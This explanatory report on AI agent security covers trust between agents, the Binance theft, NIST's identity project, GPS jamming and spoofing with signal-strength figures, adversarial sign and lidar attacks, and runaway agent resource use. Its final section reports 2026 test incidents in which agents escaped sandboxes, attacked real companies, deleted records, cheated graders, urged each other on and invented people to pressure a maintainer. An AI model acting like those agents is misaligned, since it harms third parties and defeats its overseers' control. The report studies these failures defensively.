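The other agents in the scenario trusted the procurement agent without checking its output. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an attacker who compromises one agent can also reach the agents that fully trust it. Suppose agent B reads suppliers' price lists, agent A trusts B and places orders based on its reports, and agent C pays for whatever A orders.

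| Agent | What it may do itself | Whose output it trusts | What an attacker who controls it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Read price lists | None of the others | False prices, orders and payments |
| A | Place orders | B | Orders and payments |
| C | Make payments | A | Payments |

Agent B has the fewest permissions, but an attacker who controls it can do the most damage. The attacker can use B to report a bargain from an invented supplier, which A then orders and C pays for. B looks harmless if the operator reviews only its own permissions. To find out what an attacker could do from a given agent, the operator has to add up that agent's permissions and those of every agent that trusts it, directly or through others.

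Trust also gives an attacker more places to start. Suppose ten agents trust one another fully and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and an attacker can reach the payment system from any of them. If none of them trusted the others, the attacker would have to compromise the payment agent itself, which has a 2% chance of happening. The 18% figure is too high if the agents tend to be compromised together, for instance because they share a component.

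Mutual authentication stops an outsider from posing as B, but it does not solve this problem, because the false report in the example really does come from B. When a browser connects to a website, normally only the site presents a certificate. With mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS), which the agencies recommend for all traffic between agents and services, both sides present one, and each signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The agencies also say that mutual TLS prevents a sender from later denying a request. That slightly overstates the protection, since the signatures cover the opening of the connection and not each message. Signed commands, which the agencies recommend separately, are better evidence.

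The operator can limit the damage by restricting what A accepts from B. If A takes prices from B but accepts new suppliers only from the buying department's approved list, the attacker can still distort prices but cannot invent a supplier. The operator must write a rule for each link between agents, and the number of links can grow much faster than the number of agents. Four agents have at most 12 one-way links, and 20 have at most 380.

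Agents also pass rights to one another when they hand over work. Say a buyer may approve orders up to £10,000, while agent A may place orders up to £50,000 because it serves several departments. If the ordering system checks only A's limit, the buyer can use A to place a £40,000 order. The remedy is a token that names both the buyer and A and carries the lower of the two limits. A can then give a sub-agent a token with tighter limits, perhaps one supplier and 15 minutes, so that rights shrink at every step. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that aims to carry such limits along a chain of people and agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. They would allow delegation without approval only if it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

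### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after moving from one employee's computer to the next. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that the company published on 3 November. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were.

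In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They held several interviews for a company that did not exist, then sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies. Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies the accusation.

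The attackers in the Binance hack may not have had to deceive a model, because whoever controls an engineer's computer can usually use the tools the engineer is logged in to. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, calls the use of the victim's own AI the only new element. The other steps in Segal's account include credential reuse and an over-broad deployment permission, both familiar from thefts that involved no AI. Limiting only the AI tool to the permissions it needed would therefore have left other weaknesses open.

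Short-lived credentials also have limits. The attackers took the XRP in four minutes, so even a token that expires after ten minutes would have lasted long enough. A cap on the amount that can leave a wallet in an hour would probably have saved more. A second approval might have too, provided it came from outside the wallet team, since the attackers had already compromised several of that team's computers.

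Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

### NIST's project on agent identity

Most of the techniques described above are older than AI agents. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds sample security systems from commercial products, wants to demonstrate how they could work for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the idea in February in a concept paper for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

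The proposed project would build on existing standards. OAuth would govern what an agent may do, and OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth, would confirm who the agent or its user is. A framework called SPIFFE would issue cryptographic identities to running programs, and another standard, SCIM, could create and withdraw those identities across many systems. The paper also includes the Model Context Protocol, which relies on OAuth and lets agents find and use tools. The project would try to use these standards to distinguish agents from people, grant and enforce agents' permissions, tie each agent to the user it acts for, log its actions and track where its data came from.

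Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents within an organisation, such as assistants for office work, security analysis or software development, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. If a company's purchasing agent dealt with a supplier's agent, the first phase would cover only the company's own agent. Internal agents are easier to cover because a company can issue identities to them. NIST notes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent, and may be unable to tell it from a human customer if the customer has given it a password.

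People inside companies also often give agents their personal and work credentials as a shortcut, according to NIST's post, which draws on the comments on the concept paper. Another shortcut is to run an agent on an employee's own computer under the employee's account. In both cases the agent has all of that person's access, and other systems cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

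The comment period ended on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That announcement of a conference talk for 10 November still called the project "planned", and in mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has published a summary of the responses on a new online hub and now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. It has yet to publish a draft project description, and the practice guide the project is meant to produce will take longer. Operators who install agents now can use the standards, but they do not yet have an NCCoE-tested example of how to combine them.

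### What strict permissions cost

Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This difficulty is the main objection to strict permissions. Operators choose an agent over a fixed script because it can work out its own steps towards a goal, and much of that advantage disappears if someone has to foresee every step. A purchasing agent would have to stop and wait whenever a supplier had an unfamiliar ordering portal, even if its next step was sensible.

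EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that Binance had loosened some staff permissions during its push to adopt AI. On 28 November, co-CEO Yi He said that Binance would again limit employees to the information their jobs require.

One response is to grant rights as they are needed. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request a specific right, such as reading one contract, instead of holding broad access permanently. The agent then does not need a complete list of permissions in advance. However, a person has to review each request or a fixed rule has to cover it, and a hijacked agent can make requests too.

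If that judge is always a person, they soon start approving requests by reflex. NIST compares the effect to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. Developers are therefore working on "flight plans", which let the user approve a series of actions at once. The user clicks less but has to understand the whole plan before the work begins.

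Operators can also apply stricter controls to riskier actions. "Risk-tiered human oversight" was among the most frequent requests in responses to NIST's January inquiry, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest sorting actions by possible impact, likelihood and reversibility. A purchasing agent could then compare offers and draft orders freely, but would always need approval to change a supplier's bank details. This answers much of the objection where dangerous actions are few and easy to recognise. It is less convincing for an agent that searches all of a company's files, because reading them is itself the risk and looks the same whether the agent's purpose is good or bad.

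Operators can give an agent more freedom for work such as programming inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can run code without touching other systems. The agencies also recommend giving an agent little access at first and extending it as the operator learns from experience what the agent needs, though this makes the early months less productive.

Their bluntest recommendation is to keep agents to low-risk tasks, accepting that this limits automation. They advise organisations to consider first whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped. This does little to help a company that hoped to automate its purchasing, but it avoids giving a single agent access to finance, email and contracts.

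Even well-chosen permissions don't remove every risk. One reader commented under NIST's post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. For example, an agent allowed to pay approved suppliers can still pay one of them twice, and the operator needs a separate check against orders and invoices to catch that.

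## Interference with signals, sensors and computing resources

An attacker can stop or confuse an automated system without touching its software or credentials, by disturbing something it depends on. Careful permissions don't prevent a delivery drone from losing its position this way. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and exhaustion uses up the computing resources a system needs. Satellite navigation is the main target of jamming and spoofing because its signals are extremely weak and drones, ships, aircraft and some self-driving vehicles rely on it.

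### Why a small jammer is enough

The US Global Positioning System (GPS), Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and Europe's Galileo are global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). A GPS satellite transmits from about 20,000 km up, and its signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or about 1.4 × 10^−16 watts.

A one-watt jammer transmits at 30 dBm. With a clear line of sight and simple antennas at both ends, the signal weakens on the way by

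loss in dB = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz).

At 10 km and GPS's main civilian frequency of 1,575 MHz, the three terms are 32.4, 20 and 63.9, which add up to a loss of about 116 dB. The jammer's signal therefore arrives at 30 − 116 = −86 dBm, about 42 dB above the satellite's, or about 16,000 times stronger.

Receivers can cope with some jamming because they hold a copy of the code that each satellite sends and can use it to pick the signal out from much stronger noise. But a jamming signal 42 dB stronger than the satellite's is at or beyond what most ordinary civilian receivers tolerate. The received jamming power falls with the square of the distance, so at 100 km it would still be about 160 times stronger than the satellite's. Buildings, hills and the curve of the Earth usually protect a car well before that distance, but an aircraft at cruising height has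 a direct line of sight to transmitters hundreds of kilometres away.

### How a false signal moves a position

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. Each signal includes the time it was sent, and the receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by about 300 metres.

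A spoofer transmits imitations of navigation satellites' signals with altered timing. If it delays them all equally, the receiver's clock is wrong but its computed position stays the same. To move that position 300 metres east, the spoofer must make a satellite low in the east seem almost 300 metres nearer and one low in the west almost 300 metres further away, while hardly changing the apparent distance of one overhead. Many receivers use signals from extra satellites to check for a single faulty signal, but a set of false signals that agree with one another passes this check.

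A jammed receiver gives no position, which is usually obvious (Faqir, 2025, *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report*), whereas a spoofed one gives a wrong position that may look normal. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the international airline trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because false positions sometimes reach the cockpit without warning. The US Army appears to have made the same judgement at its White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where some tests involve spoofed GPS signals. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers along the perimeter to drown out the spoofed signals, so that civilian aircraft would lose the signal rather than follow a false one.

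Spoofing is easier to notice when it shifts a reported position by a large distance. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes how ships' reported positions near the Strait of Hormuz jumped to airports and even a nuclear power plant in 2026. A captain would recognise such positions as false, but a program without a plausibility check might accept them. A shift of a few metres in a narrow channel is easier to miss.

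### The scale in 2025 and 2026

IATA collects flight data from more than 300 operators. Their aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and, on provisional figures, 57.1 times in 2025. The small rise in the last year is only weak evidence that the problem is levelling off, because late reports may still raise the 2025 figure and the programme does not yet measure spoofing, which has grown faster. Reported spoofing was up 193% and reported jamming 67% compared with 2023, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

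Interference can affect receivers after it ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of cases in which receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. Most of the affected regions, including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic, are near conflicts, and IATA considers armed forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. But *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (IATA and ALTA, 2026) also reports a marked increase in interference since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

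The worst figures for signal disruption at sea come from the Gulf. In an advisory of 11 March, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that warns merchant ships of danger, counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours in the approaches to the Strait of Hormuz and neighbouring waters. Inside GNSS reports an estimate of about 1,100 ships affected since the air campaign against Iran began. Neither figure measures how many ships were in danger, since both include brief losses of signal in open water.

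Interference with a ship's satellite receiver can also affect other equipment on board. GPS World's *RIN report* summarises a study by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, which surveyed more than 300 captains and 100 other experts. Radar, radios, speed logs and ships' clocks are often connected to the receiver, although many of them do not need it for their main function. A crew that loses its position may therefore also lose some of the instruments it would use to work out where the ship is.

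Accidents are harder to attribute. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and the tracking company Pole Star Global pointed to falsified position data. The ship's owner has not confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

### The New Mexico crash

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance hit a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and two flight nurses died. The aircraft was not an automated system, but few cases show in such detail what people do when they lose GPS. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

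Shortly after midnight, a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. They replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller gave them one and, at 12:01, asked a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. The supervisor contacted the military at about 12:05, and by 12:08 the aircraft's position broadcasts had returned to their normal rate. Meanwhile, three other aircraft had reported losing GPS.

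The crew then said they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At about 12:10 the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming, and the broadcasts became patchy again. There was no moon, and the Capitan Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft hit high ground about five minutes later.

The NTSB has not yet assigned a cause, but *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a July safety notice from the Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin, states that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. The preliminary report supports that much, since the crew reported the loss, but it doesn't explain why they flew into a ridge after saying they could see their destination. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026), by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots,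 describes other difficulties. The lack of a weather report at the airport ruled out both of the airport's instrument approaches and may have made it harder to set the altimeter, and the crew had less than an hour to prepare.

The military had announced the jamming in advance, and the notice was in the crew's briefing. It gave the affected area as coded coordinates and a radius, without a map. AOPA considers it unclear whether the crew had taken in the notice.

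### Cross-checks, backups and signed signals

IATA wants crews to check the satellite position against ground-based radio beacons, inertial sensors, the view outside and air traffic control's radar, and to switch to one of these if the satellite position looks wrong. In July 2026 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), added new training requirements and standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference. It also wants air traffic control to keep enough capacity, because each aircraft that loses its position needs a controller's attention.

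A drone has to make these comparisons in software. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so nobody can jam them by radio. But their errors build up, so they are a good substitute only for a short time. A camera can match the ground against stored images if there is enough light and detail.

C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, described an older accident in which a drone lost GPS to signal interference at about 65 feet and drifted away on the wind at 15 miles per hour. The pilot repeatedly pressed "return home", but the drone did not respond and hit the roof of a house. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a report by the UK's air accident investigators, describes an accident to a drone that did have backups. A faulty module managed both its visual navigation and the switch to alternatives such as GPS. When the module failed, the drone could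 not change over, and the operator deliberately brought it down. No attacker was involved, but a jammer could expose the same weakness, so an operator needs to test the changeover as well as the backup.

Ships may get a backup for satellite navigation. In June 2026 a committee of the International Maritime Organization finished draft standards for receivers that use R-mode, which finds a ship's position using transmitters on land. The draft standards go to the organisation's safety committee for approval this month, according to DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* (2026). Approval would set minimum requirements for the receivers, but coastal states would still have to provide the transmitters.

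Signal authentication is designed to counter only spoofing. Since July 2025 Galileo has offered a free service that adds cryptographic proof to the data its satellites send. A receiver gets a short code computed from the data with a secret key, then checks the code using the key, which is sent some seconds later. A spoofer who invents data cannot compute the right code before the key is released. The service does not fully protect the timing, because an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late with their valid codes. GPS's ordinary civilian signal has no such proof.

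Measurements in the Baltic show how an attacker can get around both authentication and the use of several satellite systems. heise online's *Study* reports that attackers there broadcast false GPS signals while jamming GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou. A standard receiver then has only the false GPS signals and loses the Galileo signals it could have authenticated. A receiver can treat the sudden loss of three systems as a warning, but only if its makers designed it to do so. IATA accepts that receivers for several systems can improve reliability, but it recommends evaluating their higher cost and how well they work against interference across the whole frequency range.

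Authorities could also find the source of the interference and switch it off. The US Federal Aviation Administration can't do this promptly because it has no continuous monitoring, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). It investigates only after someone reports a problem, partly because it lacks money. The report makes nine recommendations.

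### The ban on jammers

In the United States, the Communications Act forbids making, importing, selling or using jammers, with narrow exceptions that mainly concern the federal government. It separately forbids wilful interference with licensed or government radio signals. A driver who uses a jammer only to hide a vehicle from an employer's tracking system breaks the law, just as an attacker does.

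In 2012, a truck driver passing Newark airport in New Jersey interfered with its GPS equipment, which GAO describes as accidental. The driver had meant to jam the tracker in a company truck. Federal Communications Commission agents traced the signal to the truck, and in August 2013 the commission proposed a fine of $31,875. The case shows how much work it takes to catch one small, moving jammer.

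The law constrains militaries, the largest source of interference, much less. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, leaves states free to run their military radio installations and requires only that these avoid harmful interference "so far as possible". In ITU's *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge* (2025), the UN's telecommunications, aviation and maritime agencies expressed "grave concern" and called on states to protect the satellite navigation band, but they cannot fine militaries that ignore them.

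### Altered road signs and false lidar returns

A self-driving car can misidentify what is in front of it even when its location data is accurate. ASD's ACSC and its partners mention "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model misclassify them. For a car, the input can be a physical object. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera system of a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the same camera did not make this error.

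Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tested published attacks on several commercial car models. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original laboratory studies suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after a single correct reading, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the camera during the whole approach. Laboratory studies usually score each camera image separately and so overstate the danger of hiding a sign.

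Lidar measures distance by sending laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker with a laser can add false returns, so that a car detects a nonexistent obstacle, or disrupt real returns, so that it misses an actual one. For years researchers showed this mainly in controlled settings with slow or stationary targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a vehicle's lidar from as far as 110 metres away while the vehicle was driving at 60 km/h. Their attack hid an object from the vehicle at least 96% of the time, down to a distance of 20 metres, where it is too late to brake or nearly too late.

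Commercial sign readers were harder to fool than expected, and lidar was easier. But the lidar attack required some knowledge of the sensor's timing and specialist equipment that could track and aim at a moving car, whereas the tape used to alter signs is easy to buy. A car that compares lidar with cameras, radar and a stored map is harder to fool with either method, provided it responds safely when these sources disagree. If it brakes hard at every disagreement, an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor.

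### Agents that use up their own resources

An AI agent with no antenna to jam is still open to interference through the computing power and pay-per-call services it depends on. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of sponge attacks, which deliberately use up these resources. A group of agents can also use up its own resources. In the agencies' scenario, agents keep replanning and handing tasks back and forth, and each round adds messages and tool calls until the system is under strain.

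This can happen suddenly. Suppose an agent fails at a task with probability *p* and, each time it fails, splits the task in two and passes both halves on. Each task then leads to 2*p* new ones on average, and a single request produces an average of 1 / (1 − 2*p*) tasks in all, as long as *p* is below one half. That is five tasks at a failure rate of 40% and 50 tasks at 49%, and from 50% upwards the average has no limit. Heavy load also raises the failure rate, because overloaded services answer late or not at all. A system that copes at 40% can therefore reach 50% after a modest rise in traffic, whether the traffic comes from an attacker or from ordinary use.

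In the agencies' scenario, the system slows down and the agents also begin to accept one another's invented output. A purchasing agent might receive a made-up price because the price service timed out. Then one of the affected agents picks a malicious or misconfigured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. These instructions hijack another agent, and the attacker, who had no part in the original coordination flaw, uses the trust between agents to reach sensitive data.

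Operators can stop the growth by using ordinary software outside the model to enforce fixed limits on retries, on how often agents may split a task and on spending per request. If a limit covers the whole system, an attacker can use up the day's budget and stop the purchasing agent until the next day. Separate limits for each sender or customer confine the damage better, but they are less effective against someone who can pose as many senders. To prevent invented prices, the software should hold the order when the price service does not answer and pass on an error that no agent can replace with a guess.

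## Systems that exceed their authority without an attacker

An AI agent can break its operator's rules even if nobody has planted instructions, stolen credentials or jammed a signal. In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into real organisations' computers during tests in which their operators had meant them to attack only mock targets. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) followed in October, with ten voluntary practices for such control incidents.

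### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The measures that count are those the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The word "uninstructed" excludes hijacking, however much damage it causes, because an attacker's direction counts as an instruction.

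A control incident can happen during an agent's training, testing or use, and it need not involve hacking or affect outsiders. NIST's examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority. Another example is an agent that exploits a person's configuration mistake, so an event can still count as a control incident when the operator's own error contributed to it.

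A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose a company discovers that its purchasing agent's rule for sending new suppliers to a human reviewer failed for a week. If the agent happened to deal only with known suppliers that week, it broke no limit, but the company still has a fault to fix.

The definition has to cover implicit policies, because no operator can list everything an agent must not do, but people will disagree about which policies were implied. It also sets no threshold for a "significant" action, and the agencies left severity scoring to future work.

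### Two meanings of "rogue"

ASD's ACSC and its partners use "rogue agents" mainly to mean compromised agents. TechSpot, a technology news site, used "rogue" in its everyday sense when it wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue" in incidents that involved no attacker.

Whether an attacker was involved affects who has to fix what. Suppose an agent in charge of a company's servers switches off their security updates. If an attacker did this with the agent's stolen credentials, the operator has to revoke them, find out how they leaked and check every agent that trusted this one, but the model and its goal may be sound.

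If there was no attacker, issuing new credentials doesn't fix the problem, and the agent may well switch the updates off again. The operator has to correct the agent's goal or take away its permission to do so. The developer may have to change how the model is trained, and should warn other customers, since their agents run on the same model and may take the same shortcut.

### A goal reached by an unintended route

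ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate specification gaming with the example of switching off updates to maximise uptime. Suppose the operator measures uptime as the share of minutes in a month that the server is running, and updates require one 20-minute restart. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a server that installs its updates reaches 99.95%, and one that doesn't can reach 100%. The measure doesn't reflect the security flaws that accumulate without updates, at least until someone exploits a flaw to bring the server down.

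The operator could remove the incentive by no longer counting planned restarts as downtime. It could also require the agent to install every update within 14 days, but the agent might comply without ever restarting to put the updates into effect. The most reliable fix is to remove the agent's permission to change update settings, because this works even if the downtime measure is still wrong. The agencies recommend testing agents for such shortcuts before use and giving them security constraints alongside their performance goals.

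A case involving gym bookings came to light in August 2026. According to Android Authority, a user asked OpenClaw, an AI assistant running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's software and booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The user, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether the assistant could move them up. The assistant removed another customer from the list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming and noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

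When a model learns or uses such shortcuts to get a better score in training or testing, researchers call it reward hacking. OpenAI considers reward hacking a main cause of the summer's largest incident.

### What the agents did in the 2026 tests

Before releasing a model, developers often use capture-the-flag exercises to test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. In these exercises, the model has to break into a mock target and retrieve a secret, called the flag. Developers usually switch off the public product's safeguards for these tests, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do.

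OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, left messages for one another on an internal service, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. At Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

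This evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. They carried on because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

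The agents also influenced one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. Under the October definition, the first agent's action still seems to count as uninstructed, because the go-ahead came from neither the operator nor an attacker. Some other agents refused to take part.

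Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as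 real.

The September account also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in as much depth as the others, but preliminarily considers it no more severe.

Google and Meta have said much less. Google confirmed that Gemini models broke into three companies during a test by Irregular, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached one company and changed the company's internal systems, according to unnamed sources (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta said in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during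 testing*). Huo (2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*) calls the statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised Fortune (2026) a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

These disclosures overlap, so adding them up would overstate the number of separate failures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to a single exercise whose fictional company name turned out to match a real web address. Several developers' models attacked that address. According to ComplexDiscovery, OpenAI also reported an incident from an Irregular test on 4 August, separate from the one at Hugging Face.

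The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its own test, so no escape was involved. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

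### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Disclosed by | Began | Recognised | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 May (messages between agents); 10 July (use of Hugging Face credentials) | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic's review of past tests |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August or September | Anthropic, in records it was collecting for outside investigators |
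| Google | May | Unclear; public in September | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear; public in early August | Unclear |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team |

AISI had the shortest delay, three days, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for at least seven months. Anthropic found the other three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 past runs, and that search missed some records, including those of the fourth incident.

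The delay at OpenAI was partly a failure to pass on information. In late May, an internal team saw that agents were messaging each other and had accessed the internet, despite being forbidden to go online. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. The people leading that response did not know about the messages or what they meant. The agents attacked Hugging Face within a week.

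The victims did not reliably raise the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The Wall Street Journal first reported Google's case about four months after the event, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the few AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

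### Faulty tests or misaligned models

Developers call a model misaligned when its behaviour departs from what they intended. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left it open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. A model that came across a real company could therefore take it for part of the exercise, an assumption Anthropic called arguably reasonable.

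Irregular goes further and argues that the shared incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about the models' abilities, but it doesn't explain why they attacked the site in only a small fraction of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also blames the supply chain for tests, since one partner had built all four of Anthropic's exercises.

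Anthropic no longer holds its July view. In September it wrote that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model at points in the original run and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same observations one at a time, without the preceding run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

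The other two models had more mixed results. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, treating it as part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model that had stopped unprompted in July carried on in most of the reruns.

AISI's test helps check whether a faulty set-up explains the misbehaviour, because open internet access was deliberate there. Some prompts were flawed and misled the agent into concluding that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

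The models also behaved differently from one another. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the set-up fully explained the behaviour, the models should have behaved more alike. But the comparison is rough, because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and used accounts left behind by earlier agents. Zero cases in 44 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

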